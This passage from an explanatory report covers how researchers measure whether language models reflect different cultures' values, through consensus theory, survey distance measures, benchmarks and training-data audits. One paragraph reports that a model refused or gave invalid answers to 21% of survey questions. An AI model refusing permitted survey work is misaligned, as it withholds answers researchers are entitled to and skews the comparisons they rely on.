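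Anthropology's history is another reason for caution. Schmer-Galunder acknowledges that anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration, classifying peoples for outside authorities, and compares today's AI developers to the anthropologists of 1920. Thick description can still be accurate, but this history shows that people can understand a group well and still treat it badly. For example, a company could do excellent fieldwork among a religious minority and use the results to sell products to its bereaved members.

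Schmer-Galunder proposes giving affected communities authority over how others interpret them. In the Brazilian example, that could mean letting local people reject candidate answers or refuse the project altogether. Someone would still have to decide who speaks for the community, and members such as a devout aunt and her sceptical nephew may disagree about who that should be.

### Cultural consensus theory

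Fieldworkers hear conflicting accounts and have to decide whom to believe. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a formal method for this, now called cultural consensus theory (CCT). It is like reconstructing a lost exam answer key from the students' papers. Students who know the material tend to give the same answers, while those who are guessing agree with others only by luck.

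The method makes three assumptions. Everyone in the group draws on the same answer key, people answer independently of one another, and the questions are equally difficult. Each person therefore has a fixed probability of knowing any given answer, which Romney and colleagues call the person's competence, D. Someone who doesn't know the answer guesses at random among L options. Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ then give the same answer with probability

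M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

Both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, and in that case they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and the guess matches the other person's answer one time in L. Rearranging gives the key step:

(L × M − 1) / (L − 1) = D₁ × D₂

The left side is the pair's agreement corrected for guessing, and it equals the product of their competences. A researcher can calculate it from the interviews without knowing any of the right answers.

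For example, suppose that Ana, Bruno and Carla answer a series of yes/no questions about the mourning customs of their town. Ana and Bruno give the same answer 82% of the time, and Carla matches each of them 74% of the time. With two options, the corrected agreements are 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64 and 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48, so

Ana × Bruno = 0.64
Ana × Carla = 0.48
Bruno × Carla = 0.48

Multiplying the two equations that include Ana and dividing by the third gives Ana² = 0.64, so Ana's competence is 0.8. Bruno's is then 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8, and Carla's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

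With more people, there are more equations than unknowns, so software finds the competences that fit best. This is a factor analysis of the people rather than the questions, and it should yield a single factor.

The competences then determine how much each person's answer counts. On a yes/no question, the weight is the natural logarithm of (1 + D) / (1 − D), or about 2.2 for Ana and Bruno and 1.4 for Carla. If Ana says that mourners cover the mirrors while Bruno and Carla say that they don't, "no" wins by 1.4, which gives it a probability of 80%. A very knowledgeable person can outvote the majority, since someone with a competence of 0.9 outweighs two people with competences of 0.5.

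Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The method estimated each student's competence only from how much the students agreed with one another, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with competences calculated from their actual scores. It also recovered the right answer to every question but one, which it got wrong because most students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton.

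CCT can use small samples because it assumes that each question has one shared answer and only estimates what that answer is. If average competence is 0.7, nine people are enough to settle at least 95% of yes/no questions with 99% confidence. The World Values Survey needs far larger samples because it estimates how many people hold each view.

That assumption makes CCT poorly suited to estimating preferences, and Romney and colleagues say that preference data requires other kinds of models. CCT works much better for questions about custom. The aunt and the nephew may agree completely that people in their family pray at funerals, even though they feel differently about the prayers. A developer could use CCT to learn what people customarily say to a mourner, but would need a separate survey to learn how many people would like to hear it from a chatbot.

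### When a group has no single consensus

Researchers can also use CCT to detect when its central assumption is false. Suppose Ana and Bruno belong to one religious community, and Davi and Elisa belong to another with unrelated customs. Corrected agreement is 0.64 within each pair and zero between the pairs. No set of competences can produce this pattern. Ana's and Davi's competences must both be above zero to explain Ana's agreement with Bruno and Davi's with Elisa. The product of their competences, which is the corrected agreement CCT predicts between them, must then also be above zero, but the observed value is zero. The factor analysis will find a second factor as large as the first. If the communities had opposite customs, corrected agreement between them would be negative, and some people would get negative competences.

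Romney and colleagues therefore look for a first factor that has no negative values and is several times as large as the next. They applied this test to interviews in which people in a Guatemalan town had classified 27 diseases. The 24 people asked about contagion clearly shared a set of beliefs. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, and the group's average competence was 0.82.

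Another 23 interviews concerned whether each disease needed a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, a distinction that many writers had assumed people in Latin America shared. The first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first. Romney and colleagues wondered whether they had found two subcultures, but the 12 people with positive values didn't agree among themselves either. They concluded that the town had no coherent set of beliefs about which diseases needed which remedy.

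Geertz had already rejected this kind of project in 1973, when he attacked cognitive anthropology for locating culture inside people's heads and analysing it with formal methods. Romney was among the founders of that field, according to the National Academy of Sciences (2024). Geertz wrote that knowing how to wink is not winking. Similarly, CCT could establish that everyone in a town knows that neighbours bring food to a bereaved family, but it couldn't explain what it means when one neighbour pointedly doesn't.

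However, Romney and colleagues claimed only to describe the part of culture that people store in their minds, and their approach works well alongside fieldwork. Researchers can use fieldwork to find questions worth asking, and CCT to avoid reporting one eloquent person's opinions as the beliefs of a whole town.

### Language models as informants

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used a version of CCT to compare language models with people. They took 146 questions in 12 domains from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with much more (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). They asked ten models to answer each question as someone from each country would, using six wordings of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per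 country. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 120B and several from the Llama and Qwen families. None was among the leading models of late 2026, so the results may not hold for those.

Many of the survey's questions use rating scales, so Pothugunta and Lalor measured agreement by correlating each pair of respondents' answers. They then calculated the first eigenvector of the table of correlations, which gives every respondent a loading on the main pattern of agreement. A respondent's competence is

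c = |loading| / (99th percentile of all |loadings|)

and the consensus answer is the average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence. The strength of the consensus is the share of the total variation that the first factor accounts for.

"Competence" here means agreement with the majority. Some models scored higher than the average person in some domains, but Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a higher score doesn't mean better knowledge of the culture. A member of a religious minority could know their own community's customs perfectly and still get a low score.

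Pothugunta and Lalor compared the models' consensus with the human consensus and found three kinds of failure. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for the less diverse countries and the second for the more diverse ones.

| Failure | Domain | Consensus answers that matched | Strength of models' consensus minus people's (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consensus | Happiness and well-being | 36% / 44% | −30.5 / −3.1 |
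| A false consensus | Science and technology | 48% / 36% | +15.0 / +20.2 |
| A false consensus | Economic values | 32% / 28% | +8.2 / +13.9 |
| The right consensus, held too uniformly | Corruption | 88% / 80% | +12.1 / +22.8 |
| The right consensus, held too uniformly | Religious values | 80% / 100% | +17.6 / +16.7 |

The lack of consensus on happiness appeared mainly in the less diverse countries. After correction for the number of tests, happiness was the only domain in which the two groups of countries differed significantly on either measure.

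Some of these failures sound more serious than they are. The questions under "happiness and well-being" ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime. The models' failure to agree about these hardships is weak evidence of how well they understand anyone's values.

The false consensus on science may be partly due to the answer scale. The science questions have ten possible answers, and a consensus of 7 among the models counts as a miss if the human consensus is 8. The corruption questions have only four, so a match is easier.

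The method also departs from the original CCT in important ways. Taking the absolute value of the loadings hides the negative values that Romney and colleagues used to detect disagreement, so a person who consistently opposes the majority can get a high competence score. Averaging can also place the "consensus" of a divided country at a middle position that nobody holds. The 60 sets of answers don't come from 60 independent informants, because each model answered six times. However, Pothugunta and Lalor analysed each wording of the prompt separately and found that the domain mattered more than the wording.

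The excessive uniformity of the models' answers is the most relevant finding for pluralism, since it resembles how training can turn a 70–30 split into near-unanimity. But most of the prompts called for a single number to represent how "someone from" a country would answer, and the models ran at a setting that removes randomness. A well-informed human expert given the same task would choose the most common answer every time, and ten experts would agree with one another far more than the country's population does. To test whether a model can estimate how divided people are, a researcher would have to ask it what share of the population would give each answer.

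## How a model's match to a population is measured

Researchers usually test whether a model matches a population by giving the model a survey that people in that population have already answered and comparing the two sets of answers. The resulting score depends heavily on how they ask the questions and which formula they use to compare the answers.

### From a survey question to a distance

In the car-free streets example, residents split 50–30–20 among broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and current access. A researcher gives a model the same question and options. Some developers let researchers see the probability a model assigns to each option. Where they don't, the researcher can ask the question many times and count the answers. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked one of OpenAI's GPT models each question 1,000 times, about the number of people in a national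 survey sample.

The wording of the question determines what the test measures. Asking the model which option it prefers reveals its default answer. Asking it to answer as a resident of a particular city tests steerable pluralism, the ability to reflect a specified group's views. Asking what share of the city's residents would pick each option tests its knowledge of the city. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the others, though researchers often describe all three as tests of cultural alignment.

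Suppose the model picks broad expansion 90% of the time, exemptions 10% of the time, and current access never. The simplest measure of its error is total variation, which is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4

Here pᵢ is the share of residents who chose option i, and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that chose it. A total variation of 0.4 means that 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match the residents.

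The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which engineers use to limit drift during training, doesn't work well here. It is infinite when the model never gives an answer that some people gave. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m, which is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in this case:

JS = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m) = ½ × 0.133 + ½ × 0.226 ≈ 0.18

This value is in bits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some researchers report its square root instead, here 0.42, so readers need to check which version a paper uses.

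Neither measure takes account of the order of the options. Wasserstein distance does, by counting how far answers would have to move along a scale. To match the residents, 20% of the model's answers would move one step, from broad expansion to exemptions, and another 20% would move two steps, to current access:

W = 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6

A different model with shares of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) would also have a total variation of 0.4, but its Wasserstein distance would be only 0.4, because its misplaced answers are all one step from where they should be. Wasserstein distance suits scales that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", if the steps are about equal, but it makes no sense for a list of religions, which have no natural order.

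Even a perfect model wouldn't score zero, because the human shares are estimated from a sample. If 1,200 randomly chosen residents answered the street question, sampling error alone would produce an average total variation of about 0.016. For a minority with only 60 people in the sample, the average would be about 0.07.

Small groups still need separate checks, because errors can cancel out. In the example from Wu and Bodhwani where a model swaps two equal groups' levels of support, 80% and 20%, total variation is zero for the whole population and 0.6 within each group. The population's distribution is a weighted average of the groups' distributions:

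P_H(y | x) = Σ w_g × P_H(y | x, g)

where w_g is group g's share of the population. Averaging the groups first lets an overestimate in one hide an underestimate in the other. The remedy is to calculate the distance within each group and then average the distances, which gives 0.6 here. This only catches errors in groups that the researcher thought to define. The weighted average also requires groups that don't overlap, so it can't combine "women" with "people over sixty".

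### What the tests have found

Two datasets from 2023 made these comparisons common. OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues, let researchers compare models with demographic groups in the United States. GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, did the same for countries, using questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. According to *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), models' answers in such studies repeatedly resemble those of Americans or other Westerners, even when researchers ask in another language. But the resemblance varies by topic. In Santurkar's study, OpenAI models that usually gave liberal answers gave notably conservative ones about religion.

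*Which Humans?* compared GPT's answers on 262 survey variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Atari and colleagues then measured how closely GPT's answers tracked each nation's average answers. Among the 49 nations with the necessary data, this resemblance weakened as cultural distance from the United States grew. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation among nations.

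A country's resemblance to GPT correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with both national income per person and the UN's Human Development Index. These results can't separate the influence of American culture from that of wealth. GPT was unlike any human population on two of the statistical dimensions that Atari and colleagues extracted from the answers, so "Western" describes it only approximately.

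A similar pattern appeared in a task about thinking style. Asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" go together, some people pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, and others pair hair with shampoo because people use shampoo on hair. On 20 such sets, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026), a later study from Atari's team by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with answers from 90,802 people. The questionnaire covers six concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2026) explains in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models tended to overestimate moral concern in Western countries such as Canada and underestimate it in others,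 such as Nigeria and Indonesia. Their errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models still underestimated moral concern when the team used local languages in nine countries.

Differences in how people in each nation use rating scales could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it, because the errors also varied by type of concern. For example, the models underestimated concern for equality and purity in most nations.

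Zewail and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and models of similar age from Meta and Google, all old by late 2026. In *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), Atari says that repeating the earlier survey test with newer models, and in Spanish, made little difference to the results.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with those of 50,116 European Social Survey respondents in 30 countries. They avoided the World Values Survey partly because current models have probably seen its questions and published results during training. Memorised results would be a particular problem when a researcher asks a model to predict a country's answers. The European survey is also public, so using it reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

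For each question, Wightman and colleagues scored a model's agreement with one person as

A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

and then averaged over questions and people. The models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians, a gap of 0.09. They also agreed more with people who were richer, more educated and less religious. Muslims were 0.035 below the average for the whole sample, the lowest of any social group. Some of the questions concerned gender equality and same-sex couples, and Wightman and colleagues suggest that traditional views on these may account for much of the religious difference.

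A person's country accounted for 7% to 28% of the variation in agreement, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics, such as education and religion, raised this to between 28% and 43%. Most of the variation was therefore among people from the same country with similar backgrounds. On the 21 questions from Schwartz's theory of values, country accounted for much less of the variation for most models.

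The models' overall scores, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, are harder to interpret because this formula favours middling answers. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale. A model that always answers 3 would score 0.76 and one that always answers 1 would score 0.60, though neither model's answers reflect how opinion varies. The two highest scorers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were the two that tended to choose the midpoint. As a sensible baseline, Wightman and colleagues calculated the score of an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint, and they concluded that such effects don't explain their main findings about groups.

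Other tests of recent models point in various directions:

- *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people in both countries, and found that American values persisted in the Chinese models.
- *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models, as Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) recounts. Most leaned toward self-expression values, but they were far apart from one another.
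- Masoud and colleagues, whose work *Calibrated to Whom?* describes, found that GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.
- In *EvalMORAAL* (2025), the best models' moral ratings correlated with World Values Survey answers at about 0.90.

A model's ratings can have a correlation as high as 0.90 with people's ratings and still contain large errors. If a model rated every action exactly two points more acceptable than people did, the correlation would be perfect. Almost everyone also judges certain actions more harshly than others, so a model can get a high correlation by predicting which actions people generally condemn, even if it captures little of how countries differ.

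### Whether the answers are stable

A test of a model's values is unreliable if the model's answers change when the options are reversed. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, checked this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to answer with an option's number or its full text. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. An apparent difference between a "Western" and a "non-Western" model could therefore come from formatting.

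Khan and colleagues ran most of their tests at a setting that makes models choose their most likely answer. This can make small changes look large. If reversing the options moves the probability of "agree" from 51% to 49%, the recorded answer switches. Reading the probabilities, or asking repeatedly with randomness on, would show a change of only two percentage points. The instability is real, but 0.114 may be a harsh standard for answers recorded this way.

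In another, indirect test, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the results. Requiring a model to give an explanation before its rating considerably changed its apparent preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but hardly affected its ratings on power distance. Some findings are evidently more robust than others, and only repeated testing can show which ones.

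The answer options can determine whether a study finds bias. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, based on forced choices between saving people in two countries. Khan and colleagues found similar inequalities with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among the 11 countries. The model may still be biased, since a tactful person might also choose "no preference" and still lean one way when forced.

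Order and wording affect people's answers to surveys, and survey methodologists' usual remedy works for models too. Researchers can randomise the order of options, use many wordings, and report the spread of results along with the average. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), for example, uses ten versions of the instructions that precede each question for every tone it tests. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, so that they can't choose whichever format gives the most striking result, and that others try to overturn the findings.

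A model that matches a divided population should vary its answers when an identical prompt is repeated. Over 20 repetitions, DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer every time on only 15% of Wightman and colleagues' questions, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's variation makes it harder to identify the model's "opinion", but it could be useful for matching a population if each answer appeared as often as people in that population give it. Wightman and colleagues' main results can't show whether this happened because they use only each model's most common answer.

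Refusals also distort comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer 21% of the time, compared with 1% for Mistral Large. Wightman and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered. This made the comparison fair but removed eight questions, several of them on controversial topics. Reporting the refusal rate for each topic would at least show readers what is missing.

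Even when a model is prompted in Arabic, its answers must be compared with those of Arabic speakers to measure how well it matches them. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that changing the prompt language shifted models' political neutrality, but the direction of the shift varied with the topic. Across 16 languages, the shifts showed no detectable relationship to speakers' answers in the World Values Survey, though 16 languages are too few to rule one out.

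Even when a model's answer to one question is stable, it may not show how well the model matches people on other questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used a single World Values Survey question, chosen because national averages covered nearly its whole scale. That makes cultural differences easy to detect, but a model could match people on this question and misjudge them on everything else. Khan and colleagues found that one or two of Hofstede's dimensions were a poor guide to how countries group together on all six. This was true of both the human data and the models' answers, so it is a limitation of the dimensions and isn't specific to AI. Researchers can address this by testing many topics and claiming a match only for the topics tested.

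### From multiple choice to conversation

A model's survey score is weak evidence of how it behaves in conversation unless someone has checked that the two agree. People rarely ask a chatbot to rate the importance of religion from 1 to 4, and a model that answers "rather important" could still leave religion out of every condolence message it writes. Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models' forced-choice answers can differ from their open-ended ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite research in which models that showed little bias in their stated answers still treated social groups differently in simulated situations.

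Researchers can instead study real conversations. In *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic analysed 300,000 of them and reduced thousands of expressed values to four axes, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. This method is much closer to ordinary use, but people may bring different problems to a chatbot in different languages, and those problems call for different answers. If Portuguese speakers asked more often about grief and German speakers about tax, Claude would probably sound warmer in Portuguese even if it treated each topic the same way in both languages. A fairer comparison would use similar requests in each language. Measuring how well a model matches a population would also require local people's judgements of the replies, such as those that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries.

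Human judgements are expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to find cultural errors in text. Their best version correctly judged whether a text contained an error about 80% of the time, more than 10% better than GPT-5, which shows that specialised training helps. However, a language model had inserted many of the errors in the training and test data, and these may be easier to spot than the mistakes models make naturally.

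What counts as an error also matters. In one of Leiter and colleagues' examples, the task is to give a typical Malaysian's answer to a survey question. The judge marks "not well at all" as a cultural error because the most common Malaysian answer is "not too well", though many Malaysians may have given the rejected answer. Training a chatbot to score well with this judge would push it toward the most common answer on every question.

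A judge that is accurate overall can still underrate replies in some languages. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's replies are appropriate in both English and Swahili. Suppose also that a judge is right 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Swahili, and that within each language it is equally likely to misjudge good and bad replies. It will approve 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the English replies but only 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the Swahili ones. The chatbot will seem 12 percentage points worse in Swahili, even though it is equally good in both languages.

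To correct for this, researchers need native speakers to label a sample of replies in each language. If a is the judge's accuracy in that language, the true share is

(observed share − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

For Swahili, this gives (0.62 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 80%. The formula requires the two kinds of mistake to be equally common. The labels must also come from more than one kind of speaker, or the correction will replace the judge's bias with the speakers' bias.

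### Flattening and caricature

When researchers ask a model to answer as people from different countries, it can make those people too similar (flattening) or too different. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found clear flattening. The models gave all countries similar scores, near the middle of the scale, on almost all of six value dimensions. The opposite error is caricature, where a model exaggerates a group's typical answer, for example by making every Brazilian devout and every Swede secular.

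Ordinary distance measures can hide flattening. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B agree with a statement, and compare three models.

| | Country A | Country B | Average total variation | Model's gap / real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | | |
| Ignores the country | 50% | 50% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Flattens | 51% | 49% | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Caricatures | 95% | 5% | 0.35 | 4.5 |

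The flattening model has the smallest distance, but it barely improves on the model that ignores the country. The problem is visible in the last column, where a faithful model would score 1. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* adopted a similar remedy, a measure that accounts for both the distance from the human answers and how far the model departs from a global average.

The caricaturing model also understates disagreement within each country, since it turns a 60–40 split into near-unanimity. Pothugunta and Lalor observed this kind of excessive agreement when they applied cultural consensus theory to models' answers. Researchers should therefore check how much answers vary within groups as well as how much they differ between them.

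Khan and colleagues tested whether instructions could make models answer like people from 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and countries was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that software had optimised on half the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. They concluded that people from other countries represented a nation better than the models did.

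That conclusion may be too strong. GlobalOpinionQA records the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer, so a country's position summarises many people, while each model gave only one answer per question. An individual Japanese person would also look erratic beside the Japanese average. It would be fairer to compare the model's distance from a country's average with that of individual citizens. Asking the model for percentages would avoid the problem. The large improvement from optimising the prompt also suggests that the first prompt caused much of the failure.

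### What benchmarks treat as culture

Anyone using these methods assumes that the test covers something worth matching. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 cultural benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and identified four ways of framing culture in them. Each would lead to a different test of how a chatbot handles a bereavement.

| Framing | What it tests | Example benchmark | A test about bereavement |
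|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts and traditions | CulturalBench | Which prayers are customary? |
| Preference | Shared attitudes | NormAd, on everyday etiquette | How many people would want a prayer? |
| Dynamics | How meaning changes with the situation | Moral Stories | Does a prayer mean something different from a chatbot than from an aunt? |
| Bias | Stereotypes and unfair treatment | BBQ | Does the chatbot assume that a mourner with an Arabic name is religious? |

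Most prominent benchmarks mainly test knowledge and preference, probably because these are the easiest to score. A chatbot could get full marks on both and still offend a mourner by reciting an appropriate prayer at the wrong time.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also describe six faults in how researchers build the benchmarks, and propose repairs. The examples below are theirs.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
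|---|---|---|
| Relying on a few online platforms | Social Chemistry 101 inherits the biases of Reddit's users | Write scenarios together with members of the communities concerned |
| Treating countries as cultures | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label | Treat nationality as one layer, alongside local, religious and migrant communities |
| Treating a few annotators as representatives | LLM-GLOBE rarely reports who its annotators were | Record annotators' backgrounds, and leave room for stories and dissent |
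| Reducing moral judgement to a scale | MoralBench turns ethics into consensus scores | Ask for explanations alongside ratings |
| Assuming that a group agrees | Social Chemistry 101 collects varied reasoning but trains models on the most common answers | Record disputes and accept more than one right answer |
| Removing context | CulturalAtlas reduces culture to trivia | Observe models in scenarios that include tone, history and power relations |

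They chose the benchmarks by hand and judged them qualitatively, and their judgements aren't always consistent. For example, they criticise BBQ for ignoring the social history behind stereotypes, but their summary doesn't list it among the benchmarks that lack context. They also didn't build a repaired benchmark and compare its results with the original's, so we don't know how much the repairs would change the ranking of models.

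Some of the repairs would make comparisons between countries harder. A scenario about a wake in one Brazilian city may have no equivalent in Jakarta, and tests that use different scenarios may differ in difficulty. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, and researchers could partly address it by combining local scenarios with a smaller set of shared questions.

Recording disagreement properly also takes many more annotators. Three people per question and a majority vote can be enough when a benchmark needs only one right answer. Estimating an even split to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 randomly chosen people per question from each group the benchmark is meant to represent.

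## How cultural bias enters through training text and fine-tuning

Researchers can use surveys and benchmarks to find out whether a chatbot's answers suit some populations better than others, but not why. A chatbot that never mentions faith to a mourner may have been trained on very little text about religious mourning, or it may have been trained on plenty and then learned from its fine-tuning examples to leave faith out. A developer would need to add more text to fix the first problem and change the fine-tuning examples to fix the second. To find out which problem a model has, researchers have started to examine training data directly and to test models partway through training.

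### How much cultural content each stage contains

For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Command A, to label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. The model recorded whether each item contained anything cultural, what kind of content it was, and which place it concerned. They used the four framings from AlKhamissi and colleagues (knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias) and added a general category for indirect references such as a currency or a named food.

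| Dataset | Used for | Items labelled | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 1,510,000 | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 62,000 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training on worked reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |

The share of cultural items rises from 12% in the SFT data to 18% in the preference data, so the "funnel" does not narrow at every stage. Sahu and colleagues write that the preference data contains less culture than the SFT data, which is true of the number of cultural items (about 11,000 against 182,000) but not of their share.

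Much of the pattern comes from mathematics, which makes up 42% of the labelled SFT items, 4% of the preference items and 89% of the reasoning items. Within the humanities and arts, the cultural share falls across the first three stages, from 88% to 49% to 36%. In seven of the eleven subject areas, the preference set has a lower cultural share than the SFT set, even though its overall share is higher.

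The 65% figure needs careful interpretation. Sahu and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, so English makes up only about a ninth of their sample, a much smaller share than in most models' training text. They also labelled whole web documents but only the prompts in post-training data, and a long web page is much more likely to mention something cultural than a one-line request. The prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" contains no cultural content, so it would count toward the 88% of SFT data labelled as non-cultural, whether the example reply offers a prayer or a breathing exercise.

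People also disagreed about the labels. Sahu and colleagues had three people label a subset in each of seven language varieties and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the cultural labels, alpha ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Some of the disagreement may be about the kind of cultural content rather than whether there was any. The drop from 65% to under 1% is too large for labelling errors to explain, but the difference between 12% and 18% is much less reliable.

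The scarcity alone does not show that models are harmed. Sahu and colleagues tried two remedies on Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. They first trained the finished model further on only the cultural examples from an SFT set. Its accuracy on NormAd, a test of everyday etiquette, rose by just 0.2 percentage points, while its accuracy in mathematics fell by 5 points. They then trained the base model on the whole SFT set, with examples labelled by topic, place and type of culture. Compared with the same training without labels, accuracy rose by 8 points on NormAd and 6 on a test of stereotyping, but fell by 1 on a test of everyday cultural knowledge. Labelling apparently helped the model make better use of the cultural examples it already had, but added no knowledge that the data lacked.

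### Why language is a poor substitute for culture

Training a chatbot on more Portuguese may not make it suit Brazilians better. When Sahu and colleagues added languages to their datasets one at a time, in order of size and starting with English, the cultural share soon stopped rising, although the number of places mentioned kept growing. They also cite *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), in which Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale found no correlation between models' abilities in a language and their cultural alignment.

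Cultural bias enters partly because text in a language is unevenly spread among the places where people speak it. Among the Spanish cultural documents that Sahu and colleagues could link to a place, 32% concerned Spain and 13% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Translation is another source of bias. If a company translates its English supervised fine-tuning examples into Portuguese, the chatbot will learn to console people in fluent Portuguese, but in the ways an English-speaking writer thought appropriate.

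India is a good test case because several developers have built models specifically for it. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six of these Indic models with six general ones, including GPT-4o. They first placed each model on the Inglehart–Welzel map of traditional and self-expression values, using its answers to ten World Values Survey questions. With ordinary English prompts, every Indic model was farther from the average Indian than the average American was.

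They then took 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and calculated each model's lean as

(similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity of India to the US)

Similarity here is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of answers. The denominator adjusts for how much the two countries' answers differ, so −1 means fully American and +1 means fully Indian. No model leaned significantly toward India under ordinary prompting. Sarvam-M, which came closest to India on the map, scored −0.22. Asking in Hindi changed the scores by only 0.06 on average.

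A model can lean toward America on this scale and still answer differently from Americans. When asked about military rule, 53% of Indians and 17% of Americans said it would be a very or somewhat good way to govern. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", an answer that 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians gave. The model's answers are closer to the Americans' but far more uniform than those of either population.

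The most direct evidence about regional training comes from comparing Indic models with the general models their developers started from. Agarwal and colleagues made this comparison using 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs.

| Starting model | Indic model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
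| Gemma-7B | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

One question is worth about 2 percentage points, so the last two changes amount to about one question each. But Gajendra's loss is substantial, and none of the four shows the clear gain that a buyer would expect from a model built for India. All the models also did better on 20 questions about the United States, though this is weaker evidence because those questions may have been easier.

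Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write short texts, such as an essay about their favourite festival, with or without AI suggestions. Suggestions from both GPT-4o and Sarvam-M pushed the writing toward Western or exoticised descriptions. The researchers blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian life, especially in pretraining. Most of the models they tested were small, and all are old by late 2026, so a newer regional model trained from scratch on local text might do better.

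"India" would still be too broad a target. *Common to Whom?* collected answers to 515 questions about everyday life from people in five regions of the country, and all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of the questions.

Models are probably also biased partly because they don't use cultural knowledge they already have. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) trained a simple classifier to read the internal state of Gemma-2-9B as the model processed statements about 22 countries' cultures. The classifier scored 53% at identifying the country, compared with 4.5% by chance. Yet when left to choose a culture, the model overwhelmingly described English-speaking ones. During pretraining or afterwards, it had learned to tell these cultures apart, but it didn't use that information unless something prompted it to.

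### The countries that models choose by default

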